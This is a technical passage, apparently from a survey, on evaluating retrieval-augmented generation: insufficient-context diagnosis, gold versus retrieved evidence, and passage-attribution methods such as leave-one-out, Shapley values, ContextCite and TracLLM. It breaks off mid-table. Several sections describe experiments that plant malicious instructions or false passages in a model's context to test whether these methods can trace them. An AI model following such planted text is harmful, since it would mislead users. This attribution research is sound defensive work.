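By this test, 55.4% of the sampled MuSiQue questions had insufficient context, although the sample came from the part of the dataset that is supposed to be answerable from the 20 passages supplied with each question. Each MuSiQue question chains together two to four simple questions, or steps. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) suggests a reason for the result. A language model judged each step separately, and by its judgments the gold paragraph answered its step only 81.7% of the time,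 though some of the failures may be the model's mistakes. At that rate, if steps fail independently, the gold paragraphs would answer every step for 67% of two-step questions (0.817²) and 45% of four-step ones (0.817⁴).

Models often answer correctly even when the context is insufficient. The large 2024 models in Joren and colleagues' study did so on 35% to 62% of such questions. Memory explains part of this, but many correct answers remained after the researchers removed questions that the model could answer without documents. Some were answers to yes-or-no questions, which a model has an even chance of guessing correctly. In other cases, the passages supplied a fact that the model was missing. For example, one question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in *Married... with Children*. The context listed the film's actresses but not their television roles,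 so a model could find the name in the text and recall the role from memory.

The documents also made models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o's rate changed little. More recently, Chen and colleagues told 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40% to 99% of the questions with insufficient evidence, although some of those answers may have been correct from memory.

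Software that detects insufficient evidence could prevent some of these errors, but testing it requires examples of insufficient evidence. An easy way to make them is to match a passage with an unrelated question, but Chen and colleagues show that this can make a poor method look accurate. They measure how often a method scores the sufficient example in a pair above the insufficient one, so guessing gives 0.5. On SQuAD 2.0, counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage scored 0.993 against unrelated questions and only 0.573 against questions that people had written about the passage but that it doesn't answer. The word count had detected a change of subject, which is much easier than judging whether evidence is sufficient.

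Their own pairs are harder. In the *Parasite* example, they could delete the birth-year passage, replace it with the award passage, or keep both needed passages and ask where the director was born. These edits still leave clues. In pairs made from HotpotQA, the replacement passage usually shared fewer words with the question, and a measure of word overlap scored 0.941. Adding the same 20 passages to both sides reduced this to 0.510, but a classifier that saw the passages without the question still scored 0.743.

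Chen and colleagues' detector, RINSE, checks whether the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and how a small language model represents the passages when it reads them together. It averaged 0.837 over six datasets, while GPT-6 Luna with Joren and colleagues' prompt averaged 0.784. The comparison gives RINSE an advantage because GPT-6 Luna could answer only yes or no, so it gave both sides of a pair the same label 26% to 57% of the time, and each tie counted as half. On passages from real retrievers, the scores were much closer, with RINSE at 0.813 and GPT-6 Luna at 0.800. The test on those passages also assumes that evidence is insufficient whenever a gold passage is missing, which is often false.

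### Useful to which model?

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, test directly whether human gold passages are the best ones. They define the usefulness of passage *d* to model *M* on question *q* as the change in accuracy that it causes:

$$u(d;\,M,\,q) = \mathrm{Acc}(M(q,d)) - \mathrm{Acc}(M(q,\varnothing))$$

The models ran without random sampling, so a passage counts as useful only if it turns a wrong answer into a right one. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, the largest of the four models.

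| Evidence | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 71.3 | 20.8 |
| 20 retrieved passages | 64.1 | 90.4 | 47.6 |
| 20 retrieved passages plus human gold | 67.4 | 91.6 | 49.3 |
| Human gold only | 73.6 | 91.4 | 70.7 |
| Only the human gold passages that are useful | 79.2 | 94.0 | 71.2 |
| All useful passages, retrieved or gold | 82.2 | 97.2 | 75.5 |

On Natural Questions, scores are 9.5 points higher with human gold passages than with retrieved ones. Adding the gold passages to the retrieved ones recovers 3.3 of those points, and then removing the retrieved ones recovers the other 6.2, so distraction lowers scores more than missing evidence does. On MS MARCO, which uses questions from Bing, removing the retrieved passages accounts for 21.4 points of a 23.0-point gap. The MS MARCO result may overstate the distraction, because another web page can support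 an acceptable answer that differs from the reference.

The useful passages beat human gold on every dataset, by 8.6 points on Natural Questions. But Zhang and colleagues found them by checking which passages led the model to the reference answer, which no retriever could do, and then tested the model on the same questions. Having 20 or more candidates per question also made it more likely that some passages would qualify by chance. If an irrelevant passage turned a wrong answer into a right one just 2% of the time, a third of the questions would have at least one "useful" passage by chance (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33).

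The 5.6-point improvement on Natural Questions from dropping unhelpful gold passages is more convincing because there are far fewer candidates to choose from. It probably comes from questions the model can already answer. By definition, these questions have no useful passages, so after the selection the model answers them from memory, whereas a gold passage might mislead it.

Zhang and colleagues also gave each model the passages that were useful to another. Models generally did best with their own useful passages, second best with human gold, and worst with another model's. Human labels thus work reasonably well across models, though they aren't ideal. Useful passages transfer poorly partly because a model's useful set includes none for questions it can answer without documents. Llama 3.1 8B answered 75.5% of the TriviaQA questions that way, so its set doesn't help a model that knows fewer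 of those answers. Readability may also play a part, since the gold passages that helped a model had lower perplexity for it than those that didn't.

Evidence that people consider better doesn't always lead to better answers either. Ghosh and colleagues used a filter to replace retrieved passages that lacked answer evidence with lower-ranked ones that had it, and compared this with replacing similar passages at random. Annotators found evidence in 14 of 15 passages that only the filter kept, compared with 11 or 12 of 15 that only the random control kept. Across 18 topics, answer scores rose by 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1 when Qwen3-30B graded the answers (95% interval 0.005 to 0.052), but didn't change when Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers. The filter improved the evidence only modestly, so any real effect on the answers would be hard to detect.

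### The claim that random documents help

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Power of Noise* that adding random documents to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 35%. If irrelevant text does help, gold evidence alone cannot be the best prompt. Later that year, *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) sorted noise into harmful and beneficial types.

*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original experiments and at first found the same effect. The accuracy of MPT, an older 7B model, rose from 18.1% with the gold passage alone to 27.6% with eight random passages added. With 14 random passages added, Llama 2's accuracy rose by about 2 points when the gold passage was right next to the question, but fell by more than 20 points when it was farther away.

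The original settings included an instruction to answer in at most five tokens or report that no answer was found, cut every reply off after 15 tokens, and left out the chat format that the models expected. With these settings, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 14.6% with the gold passage alone to 68.7% with 12 random passages. Mazuryk and colleagues traced the low score to placeholder text, such as rows of underscores, which the model wrote instead of an answer.

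With the chat format, a 100-token limit and a simple instruction to extract the answer, Llama 3 now scored 87.0% with the gold passage alone and 85.1% with 14 random passages added. Four other models lost between 0.2 and 2.6 points. Under a differently worded instruction, Qwen2.5 gained 2.2 points from random passages, so they may still help slightly in some settings. *URAG* (2026) added ten random documents to ten retrieved ones and found that accuracy fell sharply on two tasks and held steady on another.

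The random-document result is therefore weak evidence against treating the gold score as a ceiling. However, Llama 3's score with the same gold passage rose from 14.6% to 87.0% when the prompt and length limit changed, so a gold score can depend as much on the setup as on the evidence.

### How faulty labels change the gap

Faults in the labels and scoring can make the gap too small or too large.

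| Fault | Gold score | Retrieved score | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gold passage doesn't answer the question | Too low | Unaffected | Too small |
| An unlabelled passage also answers the question | Unaffected | Unaffected | Right overall, but wrongly split by coverage |
| Credit requires the official evidence as well as the right answer | Unaffected | Too low | Too large |
| A retrieved passage supports an acceptable answer that differs from the reference | Unaffected | Too low | Too large |

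Unlabelled evidence is common. In an example from *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026), a user asks why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars. The retriever finds a document explaining that the meter's enzyme reacts only with D-glucose. The gold document contains the same passage word for word, but the dataset labels the retrieved copy as irrelevant.

Kochergin and Konovalov tested four retrievers on 858 conversational questions and looked at the cases where the top five results included no gold document. A language model judged that the results still contained the answer in 28% of these cases for the weakest retriever and 72% for the strongest. Other judges gave different percentages but the same trend. Better retrievers find more of the evidence that the labels omit, so the labels understate their coverage more. Answers from a small reader model,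 Qwen3-4B, were consistent with the judge's decisions: it answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly when the judge had considered the results sufficient, and 23% to 30% when it had not. On *MTRAG*, where human annotators had marked the passages, the share of cases without a gold document that were judged to contain the answer rose from 23% for the weakest retriever to about 40% for the two strongest.

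False misses distort the split by coverage. Suppose that a share *f* of the questions counted as missed had sufficient evidence after all, and that the model did as well on them as on covered questions. The loss on a real miss is then

$$G_{\text{real miss}} = \frac{G_m - f\,G_c}{1-f}$$

In the earlier VELD-QA example, a strong model lost 37 points on missed questions and 3 on covered ones. If *f* were 0.4, as on *MTRAG*, the loss on a real miss would be (37 − 1.2)/0.6, or about 60 points. Real misses would make up 8.8% of the questions instead of 14.7%, but their total contribution to the gap would hardly change (5.3 points instead of 5.4). VELD-QA may well have fewer false misses than *MTRAG*. It is unlikely to have many more, because a higher *f* would imply a loss of more than 60 points on each real miss, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained only about 60 points from having the gold pages.

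Another problem is that questions that need several facts may have more than one valid route to the answer. *ConRAG* (2026) found that valid alternative routes were common, although crediting them didn't change the ranking of the systems it compared. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) reviewed correct answers whose evidence had failed the official check, and found complete chains of support that the dataset doesn't list. In the gold condition, the model sees only the official evidence, so it can't lose credit for finding another route. Scores that require the official evidence therefore exaggerate the gap between retrieved and gold evidence.

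### Using gold as a reference point

Let $A_{\text{best}}$ be a model's accuracy with the best possible selection of passages from the collection. The annotators' selection is one of the candidates, so

$$A_{\text{best}} \ge A_{\text{gold}} \quad\text{and}\quad A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{retrieved}} \ge A_{\text{gold}} - A_{\text{retrieved}}$$

If the scoring is sound, the model could score at least as high with the best possible evidence as it does with gold evidence, so the gap between its scores with retrieved and gold evidence is a low estimate of what better retrieval could recover. A practical retriever may never recover that much, because it has to choose passages without knowing the answer. The number of errors that remain with gold evidence is a high estimate of the model's own failures, since other passages might fix some of them.

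Gold evidence is also a sensible basis for comparing language models, because every model gets the same text and nobody chose it to suit one of them. It is less suitable for choosing a retriever. A developer who has already chosen a model learns more from the answers it gives with each retriever's results than from how many gold passages each retriever finds. Questions that the model gets right with retrieved passages but wrong with gold ones are worth reading by hand, since a label may be faulty or a retrieved passage may suit the model better.

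## Attribution by removing passages

Tests with gold and retrieved evidence compare whole prompts, but a developer whose system gives a bad answer from ten passages wants to know which passage caused it. For example, Google's AI Overviews once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) traces that suggestion to a joke comment on Reddit that had ended up in the model's context.

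The obvious way to test whether a model used a passage is to remove it and see whether the model still gives the same answer. This measures whether the passage contributed to the answer, not whether it supports the answer.

### Leave-one-out

Let *R* be the model's answer to question *Q* with context *C*. The leave-one-out score of passage $s_i$ is the drop in the log-probability of that answer when the passage is missing:

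$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

As with perplexity, the model doesn't write a new answer, and the score depends only on the probability of the existing one. If removing a passage cuts that probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is log 9, or about 2.2. The score is zero if the probability doesn't change and negative if it rises.

A model can predict some parts of a long answer from earlier parts, whatever passages are in the prompt. For example, if a reply names Sauron in its first sentence and again in its second, the model can predict the second "Sauron" from the first. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore let the user score a single statement from the answer, given the text before it.

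The formula also needs token probabilities, which providers of closed models may not share. In *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data*, Saha Roy, Foltyn and colleagues (2024) have the model write a new answer without the passage and measure how similar it is to the original. They repeat this several times and average the results because the wording varies from run to run.

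### Two passages with the same answer

Suppose passages A and B each contain the answer and passage C is irrelevant. The model gives the answer with probability 0.9 if the prompt contains A, B or both, and 0.1 if it contains neither. Removing any one passage leaves the probability at 0.9, because A or B is still in the prompt. Leave-one-out therefore gives all three passages a score of zero, although the model would probably not have given this answer with both A and B removed.

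The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, avoids this problem. It averages the gain from adding a passage over all subsets of the other passages. If *N* is the set of *n* passages and *v(S)* is the probability of the original answer when the prompt contains only the passages in *S*, then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

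The fraction weights each subset by how often it would come up if someone added the passages one at a time in random order. A raises the probability by 0.8 in the half of the orders where it comes before B, and adds nothing in the other half because B is already there. A's Shapley value is therefore 0.4, as is B's, and C's is zero. The values add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

However, two passages can also score 0.4 each when both are indispensable. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie from one passage comparing Alice with Bob and another comparing Bob with Charlie. Suppose the probability of this answer is 0.9 with both passages and 0.1 with only one or neither. Each passage again has a Shapley value of 0.4.

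| Measure for passage A | Either A or B is enough | A and B are both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in probability when A is removed | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gain from adding A to a prompt with no passages | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The middle row is close to the usefulness test of Zhang and colleagues, who also added passages to an empty prompt. It fails on the Alice question for the same reason leave-one-out fails on duplicates, since each tests a passage in only one setting.

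The RISE method in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) credits a passage only for what the rest of the context can't supply, so it deliberately moves credit away from duplicates instead of sharing it among them. This helps show what unique information each passage adds, but someone tracing a false claim would want to see every copy of it.

In a third approach, Saha Roy and colleagues group near-identical passages and remove each group as a whole. They tested it on 364 questions for which the search had found the gold page. The top-scoring evidence came from the gold page for 79.9% of the questions with grouping and 79.1% without it. Choosing the passage most similar to the answer achieved 77.2%, about ten questions fewer than with grouping. However, the gold page is the one that supports the correct answer, so this test may miss cases where a different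 page caused the model's answer.

### ContextCite

Testing every subset quickly becomes impossible, so ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, tests a random sample and fits a simple model to the results. It works in four steps:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences, and choose a random subset to keep.
2. Remove the other sources, feed in the original answer and record its probability *p*. Convert this to the logit, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit and is therefore easier to fit with a linear model.
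3. Repeat with other random subsets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use between 32 and 256.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from the list of sources kept. The weight of each source is its score.

Let $v_j$ be a list of ones and zeros that records which sources the *j*-th run kept, and let $y_j$ be the resulting logit. The fit chooses weights *w* and a constant *b* to minimize

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(y_j - b - w^{\top} v_j\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

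The second term is a penalty on large weights, known as LASSO, which sets most of the weights to exactly zero and so lets the method work with few runs. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the context has 98 sentences and ContextCite uses only 32 runs, too few to determine 98 weights without the penalty. The fit succeeds because only two sentences matter much, and because the effect of removing both is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each.

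That additivity fails when the passages are duplicates. In the A/B/C example, fitting the linear model to all eight subsets with no penalty gives A and B a weight of 2.2 each and C a weight of zero, so it identifies the right passages. But its predictions are off. It puts the answer's probability at 0.96 with both passages, 0.75 with one and 0.25 with neither, when the true values are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. It predicts a loss from removing A alone that doesn't happen. (The weights would also be 2.2 if both passages were needed, so ContextCite has the same ambiguity as the Shapley value.)

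Another difficulty with using single sentences is that they often depend on their neighbours, as Saha Roy and colleagues point out. If the prompt keeps "It opened in 1889" but loses the sentence naming the building, the model may no longer be able to use the date.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found several uses for the scores. Llama 3 8B was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it saw only the highest-scoring sources than when it saw the full context. Answering again from only those sources raised its F1 on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, which fits the evidence that extra text distracts models. When the researchers planted a malicious instruction in the context, ContextCite ranked it first more than 95% of the time.

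### Copies in real documents

Duplicates are fairly common in MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long PDF files. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *One Fact, Many Places* that in 19.5% of the usable test questions, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the gold evidence, often as a sentence repeating a value from a chart. Claude, an AI model, did the annotation, and human reviewers found that it had missed some copies. Correcting for this would raise the share to around 30% to 33%.

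They then tested how copies of a fact affect removal methods. Each prompt contained six pages, including the gold page and, if one existed, a copy of the fact. They covered the gold evidence with gray boxes, and in a separate run they also covered every known copy. The table includes only questions that had a copy and that the model answered correctly when nothing was covered.

| Model | Answers tested | Still correct, gold covered | Still correct, all copies covered | Correct in the first case but not the second |
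|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 55.2% |
| InternVL3 8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 46.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3 4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |

So for roughly half of the answers, covering the gold evidence would have wrongly suggested that the model didn't need the document. Covering random areas of the same size changed only 4% to 10% of answers. The samples are small, and Yuan and colleagues chose questions where the fact also appeared outside the gold evidence, so the percentages don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Still, the effect is large enough to be convincing. When the fact appeared only in the gold evidence, covering it left 11% to 33% of the answers correct.

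ContextCite split the credit much as the A/B/C example would suggest. With 128 runs per question on the text-only model, the gold block of text ranked 13th on average when there was a copy and between second and third when there wasn't. Copying cut its score to about a third, while all the copies together scored about as much as a single gold block. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes a similar result from CUE-R, an experiment in which duplicating a retrieved item word for word shifted the attribution but left overall correctness unchanged.

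Covering all the copies tests whether the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model used. If passages A and B both state the fact, the results of covering A, B or both would be the same whichever one the model used.

### The number of model runs

| Method | Runs for *n* passages | 10 passages | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | *n* + 1 | 11 | 201 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 1,024 | about 10⁶⁰ |
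| Shapley values from 50 random orders | about 50*n* | 500 | 10,000 |
| ContextCite | chosen by the user | 32 to 256 | 32 to 256 |

Sampling random orders makes Shapley values affordable but less precise. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, derive a limit on the sampling error. For *M* orders, a value function between 0 and 1, and a failure probability of δ, no estimate is off by more than

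$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{M}}$$

With ten passages, 50 orders and 95% confidence, the limit on the error is 0.49, which is too loose to be useful for a score of 0.4. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 4,800 orders, far more work than testing all 1,024 subsets. These limits are for the worst case, and actual errors are usually much smaller. Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by training a network of 3 million parameters to predict how useful a set of sentences is. The network is small enough to run many times, but the scores then describe its predictions rather than the language model's behaviour.

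*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) speeds up leave-one-out with three shortcuts. The first is to store and reuse the model's intermediate results. A model reads from left to right, so removing the eighth passage doesn't affect its processing of the first seven. Reusing that work made the calculation about 1.6 times as fast. The second is to remove whole paragraphs first, then test individual sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. The third is to use a smaller model from the same family to calculate the scores. Llama 3.1 70B still generates the answer, but a model with 8 billion or even 1 billion parameters calculates how the answer's probability changes. On HotpotQA, the 8B and 1B models' scores had correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 with those of the 70B model.

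Combining the shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast. The results still approximate leave-one-out, so duplicates remain a problem. Removing a whole paragraph helps only if it contains both copies. A smaller model may also need a passage that the larger one doesn't, for instance because the larger one learned the fact in training.

Wang and colleagues' TracLLM narrows the search for the *K* most important passages. It divides the context into groups, scores each group, keeps the *K* highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and repeats until each group is a single passage. With 200 passages and *K* = 5, this takes six rounds with at most ten groups each, so Shapley scoring needs about 58 runs per random order instead of 200.

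Wang and colleagues also average only the largest gains, for example the top 20%, because they found that many of the gains in a Shapley average are uninformative. In the A/B/C example, A and B each have a gain of 0.8 in half of the orders, so their scores would each rise from 0.4 to 0.8. The scores no longer add up to the total gain, but a passage doesn't lose credit for having a copy, which helps when looking for planted text.

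A method from November 2026 removes the dependence on length altogether, at least in theory. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate every leave-one-out value to within an error proportional to ε with a number of runs that grows as

$$\min\left\{n,\ \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

Once a prompt is long enough, the second term is smaller, and making the prompt longer doesn't add runs. The method fades tokens out instead of deleting them, by reducing the model's attention to them. One backward pass through the network shows how fading each token slightly would affect the answer. The method then uses random combinations of tokens to estimate the more complicated effects for all tokens at once, and directly tests the few tokens whose estimates are still too uncertain.

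The guarantee assumes what Liaw and colleagues call stability, meaning roughly that these more complicated effects shrink fast enough to ignore beyond a certain point. They found signs of stability in Llama 3.2 1B, the one small model they tried. They also proved that, under the same assumption, no method of this type can work with substantially fewer runs. For a RAG prompt with ten passages, the theory makes no practical difference, because 11 ordinary runs give the exact leave-one-out scores. The method is more promising for scoring individual tokens in very long prompts.

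### Checking the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose two checks. The first removes the *k* highest-scoring sources together and measures the drop in the answer's log-probability. A larger drop means the method found sources that mattered more. The second check tests whether the scores predict the effects of new random removals. It adds up the scores of the sources that remain after each removal and calculates the rank correlation between these sums and the answer's actual probabilities, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

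In the A/B/C example, removing only the top passage doesn't distinguish the methods, since no single removal has any effect. Removing the top two does. Shapley values and ContextCite both rank A and B highest, and removing them lowers the log-probability by 2.2. Leave-one-out gives all three passages the same score, so it would select that pair only by chance. On the prediction check, Shapley values reach a correlation of 0.82 over the eight subsets. The correlation is below 1 because they predict that two copies are better than one.

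Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the checks with two small models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. This is good evidence that ContextCite predicts the effects of removal, but the checks favour methods that learn from removals. The prediction check also uses prompts with about half their sentences missing, and a model may behave differently on these than on normal text.

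Wang and colleagues avoid some of this circularity by planting the cause themselves. In one test, they added five false passages per question to a search collection, any one of which was usually enough to produce the wrong answer. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, received 50 retrieved passages. In another test, they inserted the same malicious instruction five times into a long document. Precision is the share of the passages each method picked that were planted.

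| Method | False passages (Natural Questions), precision | Seconds | Planted instructions (MuSiQue), precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.24 | 33 | 0.17 | 192 |
| Shapley values | 0.82 | 152 | 0.68 | 456 |
| ContextCite | 0.83 | 180 | 0.72 | 411 |
| Each passage alone | 0.87 | 2 | 0.94 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.89 | 144 | 0.94 | 404 |

Leave-one-out does badly, as expected when every planted passage has four copies or near-copies. Surprisingly, the simplest method, testing each passage alone, is almost as accurate as TracLLM and takes about a hundredth of the time. The experiment suits this method because each planted text works on its own. It would do much worse on questions like the one about Alice and Charlie.

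### RAG-E and the retriever's first choice

Removal scores can also show whether the generator relies on the documents that the retriever ranked highest. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) built a framework for this, called RAG-E, in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*. They tested two retrievers (DRAGON and Arctic Embed 2) with three generators (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B). They used 200 questions from PopQA, which asks for single facts; 100 from QAMPARI, whose questions each have several answers; and 100 from TREC CAsT, a set of conversational searches.

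Each generator received the top ten documents in order, with a note that the retriever had ranked them by relevance. The documents were short, averaging between 49 and 90 words. RAG-E estimated Shapley values from 100 of the 1,024 possible subsets, separately for every token of the answer, and added them up for each document. (For the retriever, it used integrated gradients, which work from the network's internal calculations.)

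Scoring each token separately seems to improve attribution. In a check that removed documents in order of importance and then in reverse order, RAG-E's method scored about 0.7 and ContextCite scored 0.38, where higher is better. LIME, an older method very similar to ContextCite, also scored about 0.7 when it scored each token. So the gap is probably because ContextCite gives a single score for the whole answer, which the check had to spread evenly over the tokens.

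Randl and colleagues use the term "wasted retrieval" for cases where the retriever's top-ranked document isn't among the three that contributed most to the answer. The table shows how often this happened.

| Dataset | Retriever | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | DRAGON | 77.5% | 72.0% | 40.5% |
| PopQA | Arctic Embed 2 | 76.5% | 74.5% | 41.5% |
| TREC CAsT | DRAGON | 40.0% | 32.0% | 47.0% |
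| TREC CAsT | Arctic Embed 2 | 34.0% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| QAMPARI | DRAGON | 23.0% | 16.0% | 41.0% |
| QAMPARI | Arctic Embed 2 | 28.0% | 21.0% | 38.0% |

The retriever's first choice was not among the three documents the generator relied on most for 16% to 77.5% of questions. If the generator's use of the ten documents had nothing to do with their ranking, this would happen 70% of the time. Llama and Qwen were slightly above 70% on PopQA, so the retriever's first choice was no more likely than any other document to matter to the answer. The document the generator relied on most was outside the retriever's top three for 15% to 83% of questions.

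Randl and colleagues also propose a measure of agreement called WARG (weighted alignment between retriever and generator). They found that generators tend to draw heavily on a few documents and very little on the rest. WARG therefore counts a document as used if its share of the positive contributions is more than 1.5 times an equal share, which is 15% when there are ten documents. If the generator used *h* of *n* documents, and $\bar r$ is the average score that the retriever gave to a group of documents, then

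$$\mathrm{WARG} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{used}} - \bar r_{\text{unused}}}{\bar r_{\text{top } h} - \bar r_{\text{other } n-h}}$$

The denominator is the largest difference possible with *h* documents, and the result always lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the retriever's scores run from 10 for the first document down to 1 for the tenth, and the generator used the first and the fourth. The used documents average 8.5 and the others 4.75, a difference of 3.75. If the generator had used the top two, the averages would have been 9.5 and 4.5, a difference of 5, so WARG is 3.75/5 = 0.75.

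To test WARG, Randl and colleagues put five retrieved documents before five random ones and treated the order in the prompt as the ranking. Average WARG was between 0.40 and 0.76 in this order, and between −0.15 and −0.49 with the random documents first. Ordinary correlations separated the two cases less clearly. WARG can fail when documents are copies of each other. If seven or more of the ten documents share the credit equally, none reaches 15%, and WARG is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

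High WARG goes together with correct answers. Among answers that contained the reference answer, high scores were more than twice as common as low ones on PopQA and more than four times as common on QAMPARI. However, one wrong answer on PopQA had a perfect WARG of 1. These results don't show that agreement makes answers better, because when a question is easy to search for, the retriever is likely to rank the right document first and the generator is likely to answer correctly.

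A model is sometimes right to disregard the first document. One PopQA question asks who wrote "And did those feet in ancient time". The retriever returned passages on subjects such as the pharaoh Amenhotep II and association football. Qwen replied that the documents didn't contain the answer and correctly named William Blake. For another question, about the screenwriter of the film *May*, all the passages came from the film's Wikipedia page. When several passages contain the same name, small differences in their scores can determine which rank in the top three.

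Gold labels would help to tell these cases apart.

| First-ranked document | Generator used it | Generator made little use of it |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Retrieval and generation both worked as intended | A missed source, unless a copy or the model's own knowledge supplied the fact |
| Not gold | Distraction, or evidence that the labels omit | Good judgment |

Randl and colleagues separately report that the first document from the retriever, DRAGON, was relevant for 82% of the PopQA questions. If this figure applies to the same questions, Llama correctly ignoring irrelevant documents can explain at most 18 of its 77.5 percentage points. The other 59.5 or more would come from relevant documents that contributed little. Some of these may have had copies elsewhere in the prompt, and others may have come from the right Wikipedia page without containing the fact.

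Separating these possibilities requires labels that mark every copy of the needed fact. A researcher could then remove all the copies together. If the answer became much less likely, the model had depended on the fact, and the first document may have been only one of several that supplied it. If a wrong answer stayed just as likely, the researcher could run the question again with only the gold evidence. A correct answer would suggest that the other documents had distracted the model.

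## Attribution from gradients and internal activations

Removal tests can't show which of two duplicate passages the model used. Other methods use gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each part of the input would change the output, or activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network calculates on the way to its answer. Both need access to the model's internals, so outside researchers can use them on open models but not on Claude or GPT.

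### Integrated gradients

A language model first converts each token into a vector called an embedding. The simplest gradient method calculates how sensitive the answer's probability is to each embedding. This describes only tiny changes to the full prompt, so it has the same weakness as leave-one-out. Take the earlier example in which passages A and B both contain the answer. Let *a* and *b* be the amount of each passage in the prompt, from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and suppose that the answer's probability is

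$$F(a,b) = 0.1 + 0.8\,(a + b - ab)$$

This gives 0.9 with either passage or both, and 0.1 with neither. The gradient for A is 0.8(1 − *b*), which is zero when B is fully present. B's gradient is also zero when A is fully present, so neither passage gets any credit when both are.

Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), start from an uninformative input, the baseline, and change it gradually into the real one. For images the baseline can be a black picture, and for text it can be embeddings filled with zeros. If *F* is the output, *x* the input and *x′* the baseline, the score of the *i*-th input number is

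$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A token's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers in its embedding. In the example, *a* and *b* rise together from 0 to 1. When both equal α, A's gradient is 0.8(1 − α), which averages 0.4 over the path, so A and B score 0.4 each. These are also their Shapley values.

The scores always add up to the change in output between the baseline and the real input, a property known as completeness. By the chain rule, a small step along the path changes the output by

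$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating from 0 to 1 gives *F(x)* − *F(x′)* on the left and the sum of the scores on the right.

Completeness doesn't show that the right tokens got the credit. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) points out that other paths from the baseline to the input also satisfy completeness. A path that adds all of A before any of B gives A 0.8 and B nothing, and the total is still 0.8.

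The choice of baseline changes the result too. If the baseline already contains B, adding A makes no difference and both passages score zero. If the baseline contains half of each passage, each scores 0.1.

A neutral baseline is hard to define for text. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers four options for RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in masked words: zeros, the mask token, the padding token and the average embedding. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that the mask token works for models trained this way because they have learned to treat it as missing information. Models that write from left to right have no mask token and never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information, so the path runs through inputs unlike anything in their training.

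In *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave too much weight to tokens early in the prompt and obscured the word that decided the output. The gradients were largest near the baseline, where the input is least realistic, so that part of the integration path dominated the scores.

### The Trento study's attribution scores

Alghisi and colleagues used integrated gradients to compare the segments of a dialogue prompt. They took the 25% of tokens with the highest scores, counted how many fell in each segment, and adjusted for the segment's length. The resulting shares add up to 100%. In the table, "state" is the dialogue state, a summary of what the user wants. The last two columns give perplexity without knowledge and with gold knowledge.

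| Model | Dialogue | Instruction | Topic or state | History | Knowledge | Perplexity, none | Perplexity, gold |
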